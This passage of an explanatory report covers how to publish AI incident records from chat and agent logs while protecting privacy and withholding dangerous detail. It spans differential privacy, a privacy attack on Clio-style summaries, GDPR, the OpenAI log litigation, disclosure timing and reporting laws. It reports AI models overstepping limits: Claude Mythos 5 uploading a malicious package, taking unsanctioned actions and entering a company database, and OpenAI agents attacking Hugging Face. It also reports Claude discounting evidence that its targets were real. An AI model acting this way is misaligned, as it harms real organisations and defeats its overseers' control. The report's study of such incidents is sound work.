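Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from broad topics to narrower ones. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include facts about a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. When they audited a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. In another test, Clio assigned 94% of nearly 20,000 invented conversations to the right topic. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

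Clio works best for failures that affect many people. If a group needed at least 50 users to be reported, the results would include the 4,000 users to whom the chatbot gave the wrong deadline for a benefit, but not the three who lost money. Readers could also sometimes work out the size of a group that the threshold was meant to hide. If the database published the total of 4,000 and the 3,985 users whose outcome is unknown, a reader could subtract to learn that 15 people had a known outcome. That count identifies nobody by itself, but it might if the database also published their region and age group.

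The other drawback is lower accuracy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind the groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will always find one, however minor. A group labelled "harmful medical advice" is therefore a reason to look for incidents, but a person still has to confirm them.

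### Attacks on group summaries

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could learn one person's illness from Clio's summaries. They ran their own copy of Anthropic's system and hid invented medical chats among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and could add conversations to the sample.

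The results depended on which models ran the copy. With Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the targets and was right 98% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, the attacker named a disease for 17% of the targets and was always right. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone gave the right disease for 22% of all targets. The attack also succeeded much less often as the sample grew. With 100,000 conversations, Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 2% of targets.

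The audit step's failure is more worrying for a public database. The attacker extracted the disease from 163 summaries across all the models, and the auditing model flagged none of them. It gave more than half the highest privacy grade, on the grounds that they contained no names or places. Replacing the auditor with a stronger model did not help. A database that relied on a model to approve its records could publish summaries like these, because no single detail in them looks private.

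The same attack recovered secret software keys from 56 of 100 invented coding chats. Logs from coding agents may contain many keys, and a stolen key can expose all of a company's customers. The people running a database should therefore search the logs for keys separately from personal data.

Anthropic considers the attack impractical against its live system. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations. Each study also uses a small random sample of Claude's traffic, which would probably leave out most of the planted conversations, and Anthropic's staff check the results before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the protection then depends on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, and that outside researchers or people they know may learn details of a study in advance. (One of the three, Kairouz, also helped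 develop a rival system at Google, described below.) The attack probably poses little danger to most Claude users today, but it is a stronger objection to a permanent database, whose schedule and methods would be public.

In 2026 Anthropic opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to three outside research groups, each of which studied about 250,000 conversations. Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify anyone in them. The team identified no one, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result. The team examined what a reader could learn from the published groups, but did not test what an attacker could do by adding conversations.

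Other companies use similar protections. OpenAI's system sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the OpenAI, Microsoft and Google systems have the same kind of weaknesses, but they did not test these systems.

### Differential privacy

Clio has no mathematical guarantee, because nobody can prove what a model will write in a summary. Differential privacy offers one. A method is differentially private if adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of any result it could publish. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

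Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, M is the method, and E is any set of possible results. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much that conversation can change the probability of a result, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the conversation as without it.

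A method can meet this definition for a simple count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which usually produces values near zero and occasionally larger ones. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can add to the count, divided by ε. With ε at 1, the scale is 1 if each user can contribute one transcript and 10 if each can contribute up to ten. The table shows the range that contains the published number 95% of the time.

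| True count | One transcript per user (scale 1) | Up to ten per user (scale 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |
| 300 | 297 to 303 | 270 to 330 |
| 3,000 | 2,997 to 3,003 | 2,970 to 3,030 |

Noise at scale 10 barely changes a count of 3,000, but even at scale 1 it makes a count of 3 useless, because a reader could not tell whether the number of cases had doubled or fallen to zero.

Repeated publication weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Suppose the database's operators published a new count every month with ε at 1, and one user contributed a transcript each month. After a year, the user's total ε would be 12, and some combination of results could be over 160,000 times as likely with the user's transcripts as without them. The operators would have to publish less often, add more noise or accept weaker protection.

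### Systems with formal guarantees

Urania, from Google, applies differential privacy to the kind of summaries that Clio produces. It groups the conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group and drops the groups whose noisy size is too small. A model picks keywords from a fixed list for a sample of the conversations, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords, never the conversations, so the privacy guarantee holds even if that model doesn't follow its instructions.

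This protection removes detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those of a simplified version of Clio. With no noise, Urania covered 91% of them. The weakest privacy setting covered 72% and the strongest 8%, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting gave fairly loose privacy protection, since the parameters of its steps add up to about 5. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared. People building a safety database would need to know, because the missing topics might include the incidents they are looking for.

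Urania's guarantee covers individual conversations, not people, so someone who discusses an illness in twenty conversations has much weaker protection than someone who discusses it in only one. The guarantee also doesn't keep sensitive subjects out of published summaries. If thousands of users ask about the same illness, a summary can and should name it, because doing so reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

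Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With ε at 25, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. With ε at 50, it was between 58% and 100%. Both values of ε are so high that the mathematical guarantee means little, so the noise protected people better in practice than in theory. A different attack might be more successful.

Google's researchers now use Urania in their studies, including *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which examines how people generate images. *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer system and compares it with Urania and other methods that offer strict privacy guarantees.

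### Why rare, severe incidents are the hardest to publish

Thresholds and noise both protect people by hiding what is unusual, and the most important incidents are often unusual. The database could safely report that a model gave 3,000 people the wrong deadline, but three deaths linked to one model version would fall below any reasonable threshold. A detailed record of a single death could never satisfy differential privacy with a useful parameter, because the record would exist only if the conversation it describes were in the logs.

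A database can therefore publish common failures as counts and group summaries, with thresholds or noise to protect privacy, but it has to publish rare and severe ones as individual records. Protecting the people in those records depends on careful editing. The editor can describe in detail what the system did and say as little as possible about the person. If several cases have the same cause, one record can cover them all without saying which detail came from which case.

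The editor should then test whether the record could be used to identify someone. The UK's data protection regulator uses the idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who uses any public source to identify someone. Before publication, a second editor could play this part with a capable language model and web search. If the test narrows the record to a small group of candidates, the topic matters as well as the size of the group. Anthropic gives the example that a group of twenty people who like swimming is much less of a concern than twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship. For a record about a suicide attempt, even a group of twenty would be too small.

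Some cases will fail the test however well the editor writes them. For those cases, the database could publish only that a severe incident of a certain type occurred and let vetted reviewers see the rest under restricted access, as described in the next section.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so the first legal task is to decide whether a record is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a draft on this in July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three tests:

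- No isolation: no combination of details in the data singles out one person's information.
- No linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- No inference: nobody can draw a specific and reliable conclusion about an individual.

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous but needs further analysis. The EDPB's draft guidelines update an opinion from 2014, and their consultation was due to close on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

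The answer can differ between organisations, because one may be able to identify a person when another cannot. For a public database, the readers who matter are the likely ones best able to identify people. The EDPB cites a case about an EU press release in which the EU's highest court held that identifiability had to be assessed from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, because they were among the intended readers. The same reasoning would probably apply to a database that journalists use, so the entry would need to keep journalists, and not only ordinary readers, from recognising the midwife.

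The reference number that links each record to its transcript lets the provider identify the user, so the record may be personal data for the provider but anonymous for everyone else. If an outside organisation handled the logs on the provider's behalf, the EDPB would treat them as personal data for both.

When data is personal, four parts of the GDPR matter most. The first is purpose limitation: a company that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Searching logs for failures fits fairly well with running a safe service. Publishing individual cases is a different purpose, but the GDPR treats scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible if there are safeguards. A database might qualify as research, particularly if a university ran it. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*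 reports that the EDPB adopted separate draft guidelines on research in 2026.

A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, a legal duty or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. A duty to notify a regulator does not by itself justify publishing on the web. Turning transcripts into anonymous records is itself a use of personal data, which a legitimate interest might justify.

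Health data has stricter rules. In addition to a legitimate interest, the company needs a ground such as explicit consent or a research provision in law. Many of the most serious chatbot incidents involve illness, medicines or self-harm, so these rules apply to many of the cases that the public has most reason to know about.

The right to erasure lets people ask an organisation to delete their data, with exceptions that include freedom of expression and some research. If a record is well de-identified, the database's editors won't know whose it is, so a user would have to go through the provider, which holds the reference number. The editors could then delete the record, but not the copies that others had made, so they should assume that publication is permanent.

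### What users agreed to

Anthropic tells users on its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, that it may share aggregate insights with the public, subject to thresholds on the number of users. That covers group summaries, but would be hard to read as covering even a de-identified record of one person's crisis.

A separate setting asks whether Anthropic may use people's chats to train its models. Bitdefender's *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training* reports that it is labelled "You can help improve Claude". If users accept, Anthropic can keep their chats for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. These chats would be a tempting source for a database because older ones could still be searched when a new harm is discovered. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic took its sample of coding conversations from users who had accepted,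 and gave outside researchers only group summaries.

Consent to product improvement does not cover publishing individual cases. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and a user who lets a company train a model on a conversation has no reason to expect a public account of it. By contrast, when Anthropic interviews users for research, it tells participants that it may share their data with outside researchers or journalists, in line with the choices they make during the session.

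A provider could offer users a similar choice about sharing incidents. The best time to ask is when a user reports a problem, because the user already knows what went wrong and may want others to hear about it. But the database could not rely on consent alone. Users who don't notice a failure won't report it, and some of those who suffered most may be unable or unwilling to answer. The GDPR doesn't protect data about the dead, but a conversation that preceded a death may also describe living relatives who haven't consented.

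Providers also have to tell people who will receive their data. In a 2025 judgment discussed in the EDPB's draft, the EU's highest court held that this duty depends on whether the data was personal for the organisation that collected it, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. A provider that plans to send de-identified transcripts to a database should therefore say so when it collects the conversations.

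### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs

A US copyright case has tested how far de-identification can justify releasing chats without asking users. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and sought ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations.

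OpenAI objected that almost none of the users had anything to do with the case. It argued in a letter to the court that courts do not let people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Wang rejected the objection in December (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order because he considered the privacy safeguards adequate, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*.

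OpenAI complied, masking personal information and limiting access so that the Times could not copy or print data that wasn't directly relevant. The access limits matter as much as the masking, because if the masking missed a name in only one conversation in 10,000, 2,000 of the 20 million would still contain one. The judges accepted de-identification together with access restricted to a small number of lawyers and experts, so their decision gives little support for publishing de-identified transcripts openly.

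In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter against copied text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

In a motion of 9 July 2026, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations and redacting the sample of 20 million so heavily that it was "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The redactions reportedly hid the names of news outlets and journalists, which the publishers needed to search for. They also asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI rejects the accusations, citing the protection of its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's account of the case, which runs to the end of October, lists no ruling on the motion. In early November the publishers were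 still waiting for a decision on the main copyright question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

A safety database could easily have the same problem, whoever is right about the redactions. Software that deletes every name might remove the name of a medicine from a record about a dangerous dose, or the name of a company from a record about an agent that broke into its systems. The people who de-identify transcripts need to know what readers have to learn from each record, and a reviewer should compare the edited version with the original to check that readers can still learn it.

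The case also limits what a provider can promise. If a provider keeps transcripts longer so that investigators can check the database, a court may order it to hand them over in a dispute unrelated to safety. Providers should tell users about this risk and delete each transcript once nobody needs it as evidence.

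## Publishing records without spreading dangerous content

A record that identifies nobody can still be unsafe to publish. If a chatbot explained how to make a weapon, the instructions that make the incident serious could also help a reader make one. In an overview of incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues warn that it is dangerous to share active security threats or forms of misuse before anyone has fixed them. Editors need a safe substitute for the dangerous part and a way to let a few people see the original.

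### What to publish instead

Working instructions for weapons or attacks are the simplest content to withhold, because few readers need them to understand the failure. The record can instead give the risk category, a severity score, the number of transcripts and a sentence on what the model did. Publishing an expert's opinion of the answer also needs care, because an attacker who read that the instructions were mostly correct would learn that this model was worth asking. The public record should therefore use only a coarse score and omit the model version until the provider has fixed the problem.

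For prompts that defeat safeguards, the record can state that a user got past a safeguard, what harm it was meant to prevent, how often this happened and whether the provider has closed the gap. The prompt's wording goes to the provider and to other companies whose models may have the same weakness. Companies can also compare hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long file from its hash, so two companies with matching hashes know they hold the same prompt without showing it to each other. The comparison fails if a single character differs. Hashing is also unsafe for short items such as phone numbers, because a computer can hash every possible number and find the match.

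Sexual images of children are different because a database may not lawfully hold them at all. In the United States, the UK and many other countries possession is a crime, with no general exemption for researchers or archivists, and the law can also cover realistic images made by AI. These files must never enter the database's systems, whoever asks to see them. The record can give the category, the number of occurrences, the model version and whether a filter stopped the images before the user saw them. Fingerprints of the files belong with organisations that already keep such lists, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US, which share them with companies so that software can detect copies. If the database published the fingerprints, offenders could check which of their files the filters recognise. (The provider may also have a legal duty to report the images,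 which a later section covers.)

Publishing an affected organisation's name is most dangerous while its systems are still vulnerable, because attackers can use the name to choose a target. Publishers can give the sector and country instead, and add the name once the organisation has fixed the vulnerability or agreed to publication.

Withholding a name achieves little if the other details reveal it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry during a test, but did not name the package. By 6 September an outsider had identified it, and a journalist confirmed the identification from the registry's public data, as Hakan recounts in *Edition 14* (2026). The previous section proposed that a second editor try to identify the people in a record before publication. The same test would work for organisations and products.

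### Unrepaired flaws and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers already use a routine called coordinated disclosure for software flaws that nobody has repaired. The finder tells the software's maker privately, and they agree on a date to publish the details. Before that date, the maker repairs the flaw and users get time to install the repair. If the maker does nothing, the finder usually publishes after a deadline, since the maker could otherwise leave its users exposed indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, allows 90 days for a repair and, if the maker meets that deadline, another 30 for users to install it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days.

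A log-based database could follow the same timetable, because agents' logs can reveal flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. The OpenAI models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 used such a flaw. The editors would first publish the type of system, the severity and the date they expected to release the details.

Disclosure deadlines work better for software than for models, because a prompt that defeats one provider's safeguards may still work on another's after the first provider has fixed the problem. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In these cases, the exact wording of the prompt should stay restricted after the deadline, even when the general description becomes public.

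### Who can see the rest

Four levels of access would cover most needs. The public sees the summary. Vetted researchers see fuller records and edited transcripts on the database's own computers, under an agreement not to copy them. Investigators see the complete transcripts of a particular case, preferably on the provider's premises. The regulator sees whatever it needs to enforce the law.

A group with access to one level does not automatically see everything in the levels below it. A regulator checking whether a company warned a victim in time needs the victim's name and the dates, but seldom needs a recipe for a poison. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) divides access more finely, into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Attackers may target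 anyone who holds such material. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Access levels control only who can open a file. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit how recipients share the information afterwards. The sender puts one of the protocol's labels on a message, and anyone who wants to share the message more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the standard.

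| Label | Recipients may share it with | Possible use in the database |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Nobody else | A transcript shown to a named investigator |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in their own organisation who need it | An unrepaired flaw, sent to the software's maker |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | A warning about misuse that deployers must block now |
| GREEN | Their professional community, but not publicly | A description of a new kind of failure, for other providers' safety teams |
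| CLEAR | Anyone | The public record |

One incident may need several labels, such as CLEAR for the summary and RED for the transcript. The labels are not legally binding on their own, so the database would still need contracts with the people who see restricted material.

### Sending the question to the data

Researchers often need only a count, and a provider can supply one without releasing any transcripts. Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for monitoring the safety of medicines, works like this. Insurers and health systems keep patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. To answer a question:

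1. The FDA defines it precisely, for example how often new users of a drug go into hospital with bleeding.
2. A coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to the participating organisations.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own records, checks the output and returns the results, usually as totals.
4. The centre combines the results.

An early use of Sentinel's pilot system concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. Doctors and patients soon sent in many reports of serious bleeding, but people report problems with a new drug more readily than with an old one, and the reports didn't show how many patients had taken it safely. Sentinel could count both the patients who bled and those who didn't. It found that bleeding rates among new users of dabigatran appeared no higher than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. That first query was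 simple, however. In 2014 the FDA published a more careful comparison of over 134,000 older Medicare patients, which found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and gut. Quick totals can hide differences between patients that only a more detailed analysis will find.

A safety database could send AI providers a query in the same way. Suppose it asks how often chatbots gave dangerously wrong doses of one medicine, and three providers return these totals:

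| Provider | Cases | Conversations searched | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20,000,000 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 4,000,000 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 500,000 | 6 |

Provider C has the fewest cases but the highest rate. Three cases are too few to show that its true rate is the highest, since a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 17 per million could plausibly produce them. The comparison also assumes that all three providers used the same classifier and that it made errors at the same rate on each provider's conversations. The dangerous content never leaves the providers, though counts as small as C's may need the privacy protections described in the previous section.

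The insurers that run Sentinel's queries do not make the drugs, so they have little reason to want a particular answer. In an AI version, the provider would be counting the failures of its own product, so somebody independent would need to check that it had run the program on all the relevant logs and returned the true result.

### What redaction costs

Readers cannot check what editors withhold, and a company's first account may be wrong even if the company is candid. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how far models behave as intended). It wrote that Claude had believed the real systems it attacked were part of a simulation. On 9 September, after more analysis and experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.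 The company added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. The July report gave readers a summary and a few quotations, which were not enough to test those claims.

Anthropic has since released the transcript of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the package, alongside the September assessment. It had promised a "lightly redacted" version in July, and Hakan puts the length at 1,022 pages. Outsiders can now judge how the model treated the evidence that it was on the real internet.

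This is one transcript from seven runs across four incidents, and it shows the run that worried Anthropic most about its model. In July Anthropic said it could not yet release others because it had to protect the affected organisations. The public therefore cannot examine the four runs in which Claude got into a company's database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact it had found.

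Withholding the names of affected organisations, as Anthropic did in its October report, harms readers' understanding less, because they can usually see why a model failed without knowing who was affected. But readers then can't compare the company's account with the victim's. For example, while the Philadelphia police were unnamed, no reader could have noticed that the police and Anthropic gave different dates for Anthropic's warning about the false homicide tip.

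A database should publish an edited transcript wherever the content allows. Where it doesn't, the provider can publish the transcript's fingerprint on the day the record opens. An investigator who later sees the transcript can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that nobody has changed the file since. The fingerprint can't show that the file was complete when it was fingerprinted.

### METR's access at OpenAI and Anthropic

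Outside investigators can check some of what the public cannot see, but how much they can check depends on the terms they work under. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the attack on Hugging Face, gives the most detailed account of such terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

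The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It left out the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

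The choice of transcripts mattered as much as the redactions. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI added a broader one of 1,196, and METR substantially revised its report. To test the larger set for gaps, METR took 100 random messages that the agents had posted to a shared board and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. From this it estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An investigator could use the same method to check whether a provider had searched all its logs, as long as there was an independent trace of the activity.

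METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies and was conscious that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It writes that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents.

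The terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 9 September, allow broader access. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, with METR to publish its risk assessments.

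The eight weeks should have ended around early November. On 5 December, METR's home page featured its OpenAI investigation but no report on Anthropic's four incidents. METR's list of updates doesn't include one either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the OpenAI report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three had seen only its internal risk report, so we can infer little from the absence of redactions about how much evidence they could check.

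For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research rather than safety incidents, METR had extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it lists the important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This differs from protecting a victim or withholding dangerous instructions, and a database should mark which reason applies to each redaction.

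Outside access can still make a disagreement public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic disagree, but can't fully judge who is right. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment.

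An outside tester with its own logs depends less on the company to report an incident. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a security exercise 43 times, and in nine runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside a separate independent report.

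### A rule for deciding what goes where

Editors can apply the following rule to each detail of a record, after removing personal data:

1. If the law forbids the database to hold it, keep it out and leave it to the provider to send it to the authorised body.
2. If it would give someone who intends harm no real help, publish it.
3. If the danger will end, for example when a company repairs a flaw, restrict the detail and set a publication date now.
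4. If the danger won't end, show the detail only to people who need it to check the record or prevent a repeat.

The public record should always state what kind of detail is missing, why it is missing, and whether anyone independent has seen it. The table applies this rule to three invented records.

| Record | Public | Vetted researchers | Investigators | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives 14 users partly usable instructions for making a poison | Category, severity and number of transcripts; model version after the fix | Edited transcripts without the instructions or the prompts that defeated the safeguard | Full transcripts, read with a subject expert | Model version, number of users and date of the fix |
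| A retailer's agent breaks into a supplier's system through an unknown flaw | Sector and severity; details after the repair; name if the supplier agrees | The agent's actions, without the flaw or the name | Full transcript and both companies' names | Names, and the dates on which each company learned of it |
| An image generator produces sexual images of children | Category, number of occurrences, model version and whether a filter stopped them | Error rates of the filter | Times, filter scores and other technical data, without the images | The same technical data, and proof that the provider reported the images |

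The poison record leaves out the prompts, which researchers on safeguards would want. A researcher who needs them to test whether other models have the same weakness could apply for an investigator's access to that one case.

Deciding whether to publish the supplier's record is harder if the supplier never repairs the flaw. If the flaw is in a product that other companies use, they need to know about it, and the editors should publish after the deadline, as security researchers do. But if the supplier wrote the software only for itself, publication would mainly expose the victim to another attack. The editors should then keep the details restricted and tell the regulator that the flaw has not been repaired.

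## Reporting system failures to regulators

A company that finds an incident in its logs may have to report it to a government long before any record reaches a public database. In July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and in October 2026 the White House demanded that AI companies report incidents immediately.

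### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" (as quoted by act legal). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

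The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" allows. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

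The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. The system's provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report other serious incidents. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that this period starts once the provider knows of the incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system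 in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authority.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should not produce any reports before those dates. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, which is now out of date.

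California's SB 53, which is already in force, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From the beginning of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will usually require a report within 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Both laws define a critical safety incident essentially as California does. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an earlier version of New York's law would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

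| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Set by each country |
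| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state government | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House demand (October 2026) | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | Federal government | None stated |

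The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million, while California's maximum of $1 million would be negligible. California's penalty also applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no fine.

All the fixed deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they do little to speed up detection. Slow detection caused most of the delay in reporting the false homicide tip, and a 72-hour deadline would have cut that delay only from 81 days to 75. A company that never searches its logs will seldom miss a deadline, because it will learn of few incidents. However, Article 55 requires developers to keep track of incidents, which gives the AI Office some grounds to ask how they look for them.

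### The US federal position

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent gets out of the environment meant to contain it, which Fischer and Presta call a breakout. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing new models had no public standard for reporting incidents. Semafor has reported that the White House does not plan to publish the details of its framework for assessing the models' cybersecurity risks.

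The administration's tone changed on 9 October, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other incidents. The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) publishes the full statement, which calls this "not optional". But the statement cites no statute and sets out no enforcement mechanism. It also does not define an incident, so a company that disputed whether an event counted would have no definition to consult. Companies with a great deal of federal business, or models awaiting federal review, have reason to comply anyway.

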